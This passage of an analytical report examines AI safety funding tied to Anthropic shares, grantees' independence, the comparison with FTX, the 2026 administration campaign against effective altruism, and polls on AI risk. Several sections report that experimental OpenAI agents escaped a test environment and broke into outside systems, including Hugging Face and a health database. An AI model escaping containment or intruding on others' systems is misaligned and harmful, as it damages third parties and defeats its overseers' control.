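| 70% | $650 million | $440 million |
| 100% | $500 million | $200 million |

The loss is more serious if the funder has made promises. Suppose it has told grantees to expect $150 million a year for three years. That $450 million total was less than half of what the funder owned before the crash, but is more than all it has left afterwards. The funder would have to break some promises even if it made no new grants.

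A fall of 80% would be extreme, but the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Anthropic's customers pay mostly according to how much they use its models, so its income could drop quickly, while its bills for computing power would not. XTB's figures for Anthropic's computing commitments add up to more than $500 billion, some of it conditional. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts them at roughly $800 billion.

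Having several funders protects a safety group only if they are unlikely to fail together. If a group has three funders, each with a 10% chance of collapsing in a given year, and the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If all three hold the same shares and would collapse for the same reason, the chance is one in ten. The group's average loss is the same in both cases, but it is a hundred times as likely to lose everything at once in the second.

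A crash in AI shares would also leave less money for emergency grants. When FTX failed, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn could still rescue some of its grantees. After an AI crash, the founders, the staff, the OpenAI Foundation and Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic, would have less to give, and Good Ventures, whose fortune came from Facebook, probably would too. A yearly risk of 10% means a 41% chance of at least one such crash in five years.

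There is a respectable argument for holding AI shares anyway. The shares will probably rise if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work is most urgent, and will fall if progress stalls and the work matters less. Some effective altruists call this strategy mission hedging.

The argument for holding AI shares as a hedge works only when their prices rise and fall with the danger from AI. Prices could fall because interest rates rise or competitors sell similar models more cheaply, and neither would make AI safer. An accident involving a dangerous model could lower share prices just when governments most needed advice. A sensible funder might keep some AI shares as a hedge, but it should hold enough other assets to cover the grants it has already promised.

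### The comparison with FTX

Anthropic's wealth resembles Bankman-Fried's in ways that matter to grantees. It appeared within a few years, depends on the price of a single asset, and belongs to people who have long known the main grantmakers. Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president and works at the company. Jacobin treats Manifund's hiring of Caroline Ellison as a sign that the same people still look after one another closely.

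Anthropic's business is very different from FTX's. FTX hid an $8 billion shortfall in its customers' accounts from almost everyone, while American law requires Anthropic, as a listed company, to publish audited accounts. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion before going public and still had $131 billion. Nobody has accused it of taking customers' money. FTX once owned part of Anthropic, but FTX's bankruptcy managers sold the last of those shares in 2024.

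For grantees, the most useful difference from FTX is probably that these donations are legally harder to reclaim. FTX's creditors could demand old grants back because the money had come from an insolvent company. An Anthropic employee who donates shares is giving away their own property, so a later fall in the price would not by itself give anyone a claim on the gift. Creditors are also unlikely to reclaim the company's matching shares, since issuing them uses no cash that creditors could have claimed. If the share price crashed, groups would lose future income but would probably keep what they had already received.

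Anthropic's 5,300 employees can also decide for themselves where to give. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the animal charity Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, and expected moderately wealthy donors to play a large part. If one of them loses interest or behaves badly, a charity can turn to others. This is an improvement on relying on FTX, though the donations still depend on Anthropic's share price. Under the founders' pledge, seven people will also decide where a very large part of the money goes.

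Control of Anthropic is more concentrated than its ownership. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a company owned by the founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members are meant to have no financial stake, chooses a majority of the board. Mowshowitz thinks the founders will in practice run Anthropic indefinitely, because they and the staff can together overrule the trust. Outside shareholders therefore have little say, though they have far more information than FTX's investors did.

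### Whether grantees can oppose their donors' company

A safety group may conclude that Anthropic's models are dangerous or that governments should stop companies from building more powerful ones. If the group depends on donated Anthropic shares, acting on that conclusion could cost it money, and its staff could recognise this without anyone threatening them. If it campaigned for a law that cut the share price by 10%, for example, the founders' pledge would shrink by about $11 billion, roughly six times the field's expected funding for 2026.

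Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, objects that effective altruists have become entangled with AI companies and are too ready to let AI take charge of the future. He wants what he calls humanists to lead the opposition to the AI industry instead. His complaint is partly about money and partly about beliefs, so stricter rules on donations could reduce the financial conflict but would not satisfy someone who thinks effective altruists are too willing to let machines replace people.

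Émile Torres, who co-wrote *The TESCREAL bundle*, places more weight on the movement's record. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warns that the IPO will send billions of dollars to the movement. Torres points out that MacAskill had discussed working for "immoral organizations" to give more away, and that he and others falsely portrayed Bankman-Fried as living modestly. On this view, a movement that misjudged one rich donor so badly should not be trusted with many more.

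That history is a good reason to check what the movement's leaders say about Anthropic's founders. It is weak evidence about the founders themselves, who have not been accused of anything like Bankman-Fried's crimes. But Anthropic's staff do face the moral difficulty Torres describes. Someone who gets rich by building advanced AI while believing it could kill everyone cannot justify doing so by the size of their donations alone.

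Jacobin argues more specifically that much technical safety research, including work on how models reason and on training them with human feedback, has improved AI products without solving the safety problem. If so, a donor with AI shares can profit from funding such research, but would lose money if they funded a campaign to halt AI development and it succeeded. Even a sincere donor may find the research easier to believe in, and the field could drift towards it without anyone directing it.

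Defenders reply that some of these donors want their own companies regulated. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, yet in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Anthropic supported California's 2025 AI safety law, but the year before it had asked legislators to narrow a stricter bill before giving that bill cautious support. A company can want rules and still prefer mild ones, so these examples should only partly reassure a group that wants a complete halt.

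The founders still stand to gain personally from a high share price, even though they plan to give most of their shares away. The 20% they would keep was worth about $28 billion at the offer price, or $4 billion each on average. Even a donor who means to give away every share may want the price to stay high, so that there is more to give.

Donors can reduce the pressure on grantees by letting someone else choose the grants. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both work this way, and their applicants never have to speak to an Anthropic shareholder. The arrangement helps most when the donor cannot easily withdraw, for instance because the shares have already gone to a charity. A grantmaker who hopes for another gift next year has the same reason to be careful that the grantees had, so the arrangement helps less in that case.

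The most practical reply is that safety groups have few other sources of funding. Astralis, which refuses money from the major AI companies and their staff, expected to raise only a little over 5% of the field's forecast total for 2026. If every group followed its example, many would have to shrink or close, and the companies would face fewer outside critics. This justifies taking the money more than it answers the objection, because groups with no alternative funding have the most to lose by offending their donors.

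### Grantees' behaviour and funders' safeguards

Most of the new money has not arrived, so it is too early to see whether it changes what grantees say. Earlier gifts give some idea. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute and MIRI both received large gifts of cryptocurrency, worth about $20 million in MIRI's case, from donors whose fortunes did not depend on AI companies. The Future of Life Institute organised a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and MIRI campaigns for an international halt.

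This fits Holly Elmore's complaint that many effective altruist institutions avoid funding public campaigns for a pause. It does not prove that independent money made the two organisations bolder, because MIRI had warned about AI for many years before those gifts, and donors with similar views may have chosen it for that reason.

Other groups have criticised AI companies despite their funding. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which has taken money from Open Philanthropy. In an essay on the website that published Williams, he warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of happy AIs. A better test of grantees' independence would be whether groups that start to receive Anthropic money propose laws that would cost the company a lot, and whether they lose funding when they do.

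Funders have taken some precautions, of which Astralis's refusal is the strictest. Moskovitz and Tuna no longer profit personally from their Anthropic shares, but they have not said publicly which non-profit now holds the shares. Coefficient Giving's rules on declaring personal ties also matter more now that many friends of its staff may own AI shares.

Selling the shares would do more than any of these. A foundation that exchanges its Anthropic stake for a broad mix of investments no longer loses money when a grantee's campaign succeeds, and no longer has to cut grants when AI shares crash. Its staff may still feel loyal to its donors. Donors who believe in the company may also be reluctant to sell, and many of them cannot sell before the spring.

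Anthropic bars its Public Benefit Fund from using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. This stops the company from buying political influence through the fund, but a group lobbying for stricter AI laws would also have to fund that work from other sources.

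## The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism in 2026

In September 2026, Trump administration officials began attacking effective altruism by name, blaming it for fear of AI and for pressure to regulate the industry. Commentators sympathetic to the administration pointed to Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic and to the donors who fund AI safety groups. Much of what they said about the money was accurate, but it often did not fully support their claims.

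### The quarrel with Anthropic

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already attacked the movement in February, during a dispute over a military contract with Anthropic. His department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic asked to exclude the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to agree or lose $200 million, as Angelo (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic*.

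After the talks failed, Hegseth announced on X on 27 February that he would have Anthropic designated a supply chain risk, a label for companies whose products might endanger the military. In his statement, which the EA Forum post *Department of War* reproduces, he accused Anthropic of using "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" to strong-arm the armed forces, and mocked its "defective altruism".

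Nolan and Forlini quote this remark without a date, next to posts from September, so readers could mistake it for part of the later campaign. Hegseth was arguing about contract terms, not about donors or the risk of extinction. Effective altruism is also a weak explanation for Anthropic's position, since many people with no connection to the movement oppose mass surveillance and weapons that choose their own targets.

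The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In May, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described some officials defending the designation in court while others tried to give more agencies access to Mythos, an Anthropic model. Only about 50 companies could use Mythos at the time, and the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to 120, citing security. So some officials were treating an Anthropic model as dangerous months before their colleagues mocked people who feared AI.

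### Warnings about AI and the fight over regulation

The argument over AI laws became more urgent in July, after OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an investigation for the student newspaper the Stanford Review, puts the number of agents at more than 1,200. Two days after the disclosure, Democratic congressman Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of another AI bill. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research.

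In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei then published an essay urging the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing development. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that on 16 September members of Congress from both parties asked House leaders to advance AI safeguards, calling recent incidents "warning shots".

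Trump rejected the warnings. "The whole thing is a hoax," he told Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, on 14 September. Nolan and Forlini explain that the administration feared losing ground to China and worried that a slowdown could bring down a stock market that AI companies had pushed up. They think the administration's allies used culture-war language against effective altruism to discredit wider anxiety about AI before Congress could legislate in response.

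The movement was easy to attack. In its own 2024 survey, about 70% of respondents were left-leaning, 69% were male and 75% were white, and their average age was 32. Some members also hold views on borders, gender or animals that many Americans find strange, and ridiculing those views was easier than explaining why OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems.

### The posts of September

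On 14 September an official Department of War account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X and promised that the United States would remain "AI DOMINANT". Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports both remarks and adds that David Sacks, a former AI czar who was still advising Trump, had revived his charge about a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

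Semafor's correspondent treated the posts as an organised effort. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy. Several officials quickly targeted the same group, which fits that description. In 2025, by contrast, Sacks had been the administration's main critic of the movement's donors.

Conservatives had attacked one another over the subject before then. In May, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter, was the "witting or unwitting" face of a movement that effective altruists had started. Her group, Humans First, had called for careful regulation of AI. Sacks also accused the group of being an effective altruist front. One member, a conservative who was also an effective altruist, objected that this misrepresented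 the group. Some of its organisers may have been effective altruists, but that would not make Kremer's concerns insincere.

### The memo

About a week after the posts, a memo on effective altruism began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, report that it was written by a Trump political adviser, whom they do not name, who did not work for the White House. eNCA, carrying a report from the news agency AFP, later called it "a White House memo", which could wrongly suggest that White House staff wrote it. Singer more carefully described it as "circulating in the White House".

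The memo accused the movement of favouring "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. It said effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline". It also listed positions likely to offend conservatives, on subjects such as abortion and veganism, without directly attributing them to Amodei. It mentioned Bankman-Fried but did not connect him to those positions.

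The "shrimp over families" line distorts a real feature of the movement. Effective altruists give weight to animals and future people, and some study whether shrimp can suffer. But research on shrimp receives a tiny share of the movement's money, and the charities it is best known for protect young children from malaria.

The memo also mixed accurate and inaccurate claims about Amodei. It placed him among the people who "built the [EA] network" and called his family's connections "The Anthropic knot". The connections are real, since his sister Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky and he once advised Open Philanthropy. But Amodei was an early participant in the movement, not one of its founders.

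The White House's dislike of Anthropic also had less to do with philosophy than the memo suggests. Curi and Caputo report that Trump's circle thought the company employed too many Biden-era liberals, Democrats and odd Californians. Months earlier, when Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and the president, officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird".

### Bankman-Fried as Anthropic's "godfather"

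Commentators emphasised FTX far more than officials did. In *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, written for the conservative website Hot Air, Strom (2026) argued that Amodei and the people behind FTX came from one close circle. Strom repeated a post from a group called the Innovation Council, which correctly stated that Bankman-Fried had led Anthropic's $580 million funding round in 2022. His companies supplied $500 million of it.

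Strom also wrote that "much of the original funding" for Anthropic came from that round. This is misleading. Jaan Tallinn led the company's first round a year earlier. The FTX money was probably most of what Anthropic had raised by mid-2022, but less than 0.4% of the $141 billion it raised before going public. FTX has owned no Anthropic shares since 2024.

The word "spiritual" rests on a comparison of political tactics. Bankman-Fried gave heavily to Democrats and lobbied for cryptocurrency rules that might have suited FTX, and Strom sees Amodei doing the same with AI. A company can want rules that hurt its rivals, and safety groups should watch for this. But Altman and Musk, who run two of Anthropic's rivals, also endorsed a slowdown, and neither belongs to the effective altruism movement. Strom's statement that it is "largely the same group of people" is unsupported. Three of Bankman-Fried's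 colleagues testified that only they and he knew about the fraud, and none of the four worked at Anthropic.

### Claims about a funded network

Other critics traced money from current donors to the groups calling for regulation. On 15 September, Fox News published *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026), which reported on critics who accused Moskovitz and Coefficient Giving of fuelling a coordinated campaign of AI "doomerism". Two days later, the Washington Examiner published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), which made a similar charge. In a post on X presented as an audit, a widely debated genre, Bass (2026) called for Congress to investigate what he named the "Anthropic Network".

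The Stanford Review's account is the most detailed. Wang focuses on Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, the two non-profits that helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*, and on Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler. The table lists a verdict on each of the main funding claims.

| Claim | Made by | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving plans to spend about $1 billion on AI | Mizell | True | It matches the organisation's own forecast for 2026 |
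| Allies of Anthropic fund groups that warn about AI | Crozier | True but easily misread | Moskovitz and Tallinn invested early, but their gifts are not Anthropic's |
| Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund | Wang | True but misleading | Hedley joined Longview two years after FTX failed |
| The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports Encode | Wang | True | Encode lists it as a supporter |
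| Adler's political donations link Guidelight to Anthropic | Wang | Misleading | Adler gave money to a committee and received none from it |
| Lieu and Obernolte took donations from Anthropic | Wang | Misleading | Companies cannot legally give to federal candidates, though their staff and political committees can |
| METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is "on Anthropic's payroll" | Bass | Unsupported | The argument relies on indirect funding, not on any payment from Anthropic |

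The $17.9 million figure for Longview is accurate but can mislead. The Future Fund made its commitments in 2022, and Hedley was a director at Longview from 2024 to 2025. Effective Ventures has also repaid the part of the money that passed through it. The figure is evidence that Hedley once worked for a former FTX grantee, but not that customers' deposits helped to pay for the 2026 letter.

The evidence linking Adler to Anthropic is weaker still. He gave to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, which gets most of its money from a group that Anthropic largely funds. That suggests he and Anthropic want similar laws, but it doesn't make him part of the company.

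Bass raises a better question about METR's independence from Anthropic. He argues that Good Ventures holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic shares and funds organisations that fund METR, so METR cannot risk harming the company. Moskovitz and Tuna have not said publicly which non-profit holds their shares, so Good Ventures' holding is unconfirmed. If Bass is right about the shares, METR would have an indirect interest in Anthropic's success. That would be a reason to disclose the connection and have others check METR's work, but it would not put METR's staff under Anthropic's control.

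The same problem applies to evaluators of other companies. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which investigated the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood's main funder is therefore tied to an early investor in OpenAI's chief rival. Readers of Redwood's findings should know about this connection, although OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. The article also misleadingly attributes the "next $40bn a year" of funding to Coefficient Giving, when estimates of that size cover many donors and causes.

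The Stanford Review goes beyond these links and alleges a "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown. The evidence shows that people who had worried about AI for years knew one another, shared some funders and acted quickly when an incident gave them an opportunity. Most successful campaigns share these features. Nobody has shown that effective altruists arranged the escape of OpenAI's agents, and 1,300 employees had to decide for themselves whether to sign the letter.

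### How the movement and Anthropic responded

Zach Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism chose to explain the movement rather than fight. "Our ideas are just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes," he said in eNCA's report, and he saw the attention as a chance to be more open. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader or spokesperson, even if this meant that "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

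Robinson also said it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, because global health had received much more money for many years. He is right about the movement's history, but according to Jacobin's figures, Coefficient Giving now gives more to AI safety than to global health.

Singer responded more angrily, calling the attacks "bad faith". He contrasted the administration's cuts to foreign aid with the work of GiveWell, which he credits with directing $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives (roughly $4,100 a life). He also argued that effective altruists had been right to warn a decade earlier that AI systems might not follow human wishes, citing the OpenAI agents' attacks on Hugging Face and an Australian health database.

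Those incidents support the warning that AI agents can act in ways their developers did not intend, but they are weaker evidence for the belief Trump was ridiculing, that AI is likely to destroy humanity. Singer says he is not an "AI doomer" and thinks AI can go well.

Anthropic mostly kept its distance from the movement. Amodei has said in interviews that he is not an effective altruist, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps to shape Claude's character, said the subject was "not a theme of the organization", according to Curi and Caputo. This distance may protect the company, but it does little for the safety groups under attack. It also gives critics a reason to look for old forum posts and family ties, since the company's early links to the movement are easy to document.

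### Criticism from the left

Trump's attacks did not win effective altruists many friends on the left. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) wrote that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth. The article calls the Department of War's post "seemingly unprompted", which overlooks Hegseth's outburst in February and the warnings from AI companies that same week.

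Jacobin and the Stanford Review make overlapping complaints about effective altruists funding one another, but with opposite aims. The Stanford Review presents the network as a threat to AI development, while left-wing critics tend to see it as part of the AI industry. An AI safety group with money from Moskovitz can therefore be accused both of sabotaging AI companies and of serving them. Publishing its donors would help it answer both accusations.

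Some Democrats with money in AI were just as critical. One donor, a technology entrepreneur who had invested in an AI company, told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous". As with Sacks, the donor's investment is a reason for caution about that opinion.

### Consequences for safety organisations

There is no public evidence that the campaign had led to a federal investigation of Coefficient Giving or any other effective altruist funder by early December 2026. Reported Treasury plans to review the tax-exempt status of left-leaning groups could easily be mistaken for one. Senators objected to those plans in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026) on 2 September. The letter named groups including the Open Society Foundations and the Southern Poverty Law Center, but no AI safety organisation.

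Later that month two House Republicans, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, urged the tax authorities to examine non-profits they accused China of using to oppose data centres (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*). Their complaint was about Chinese influence, not effective altruism. But both cases give safety groups some reason to worry, because they show that politicians are willing to use tax law against non-profits whose politics they dislike.

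The clearest financial threat was to Anthropic, a company, and came from the contract dispute seven months before the September posts. None of the reporting on the campaign identifies a safety non-profit that lost a grant or government contract, or an employee who lost a job, because of it. Such losses would be hard to see from outside, because an official who stops inviting a think tank to meetings leaves no record, and a researcher who decides not to apply for a government post may never say why.

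Individual staff have at least become targets. Wang searched Hedley's and Adler's careers and Adler's political donations, and cited Hedley's talk at a 2016 effective altruism conference as evidence of a connection. A young researcher who sees this might reasonably avoid the movement's events, even if nobody has been punished for attending one.

There is no sign yet that donors have withdrawn. Robinson reported strong attendance at the movement's New York conference in October, and Anthropic raised a record sum when it went public in November, despite fears that the attacks would worry investors. But attendance doesn't measure donations, and many charities receive a large share of their gifts in December, so nobody can judge the effect on giving in 2026 until the December figures appear.

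### Public opinion on AI risk

Americans were worried about AI before the campaign began. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). Later polls by Politico, Quinnipiac University Poll (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and AP-NORC (reported by Scripps News in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026) also found widespread concern.

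| Poll | Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, reported by Jain | 29 May to 3 June | 27% thought human extinction from AI likely |
| Politico, reported by Nolan and Forlini | September | 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival |
| AP-NORC, reported by Scripps News | Published 8 October | 64% thought AI was developing too fast |

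The pollsters asked different questions, so these results do not show that concern rose from 27% to 73%. Someone can see a moderate risk of extinction without thinking extinction is likely.

Nolan and Forlini suggest that fear of AI grew after the administration started its campaign, citing the Politico figure, but the poll cannot show this because most people had probably answered before they could have heard of the campaign. Politico published it on 16 September, two days after the Department of War's post. The attack by OpenAI's agents and the warnings from company leaders are more obvious reasons for concern.

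The Politico poll suggests that Trump's voters did not share his view. Sixty percent of them saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. Landymore adds that 44% of Trump's voters agreed that developers should pause, while 40% wanted them to continue for the sake of AI's benefits. Across all respondents, only 26% dismissed the industry's warnings as a marketing stunt.

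Support for a complete halt depends on what other options a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48% of all respondents backed a pause. When Quinnipiac offered more options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans preferred slowing AI development to stopping it. Far more people, 86%, favoured requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that delayed progress.

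Political divisions have nevertheless grown since 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals worried about this rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If officials keep presenting AI safety as a left-wing cause, that gap could widen and make it harder for safety groups to find Republican allies.

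Quinnipiac University Poll asked one question both before and after the campaign began. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. After two weeks, the campaign had neither made Americans noticeably more optimistic about AI nor produced the backlash that some of its critics described. The September survey also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so safety groups that depend on those leaders' donations may struggle to win public trust whatever officials say about effective altruism.
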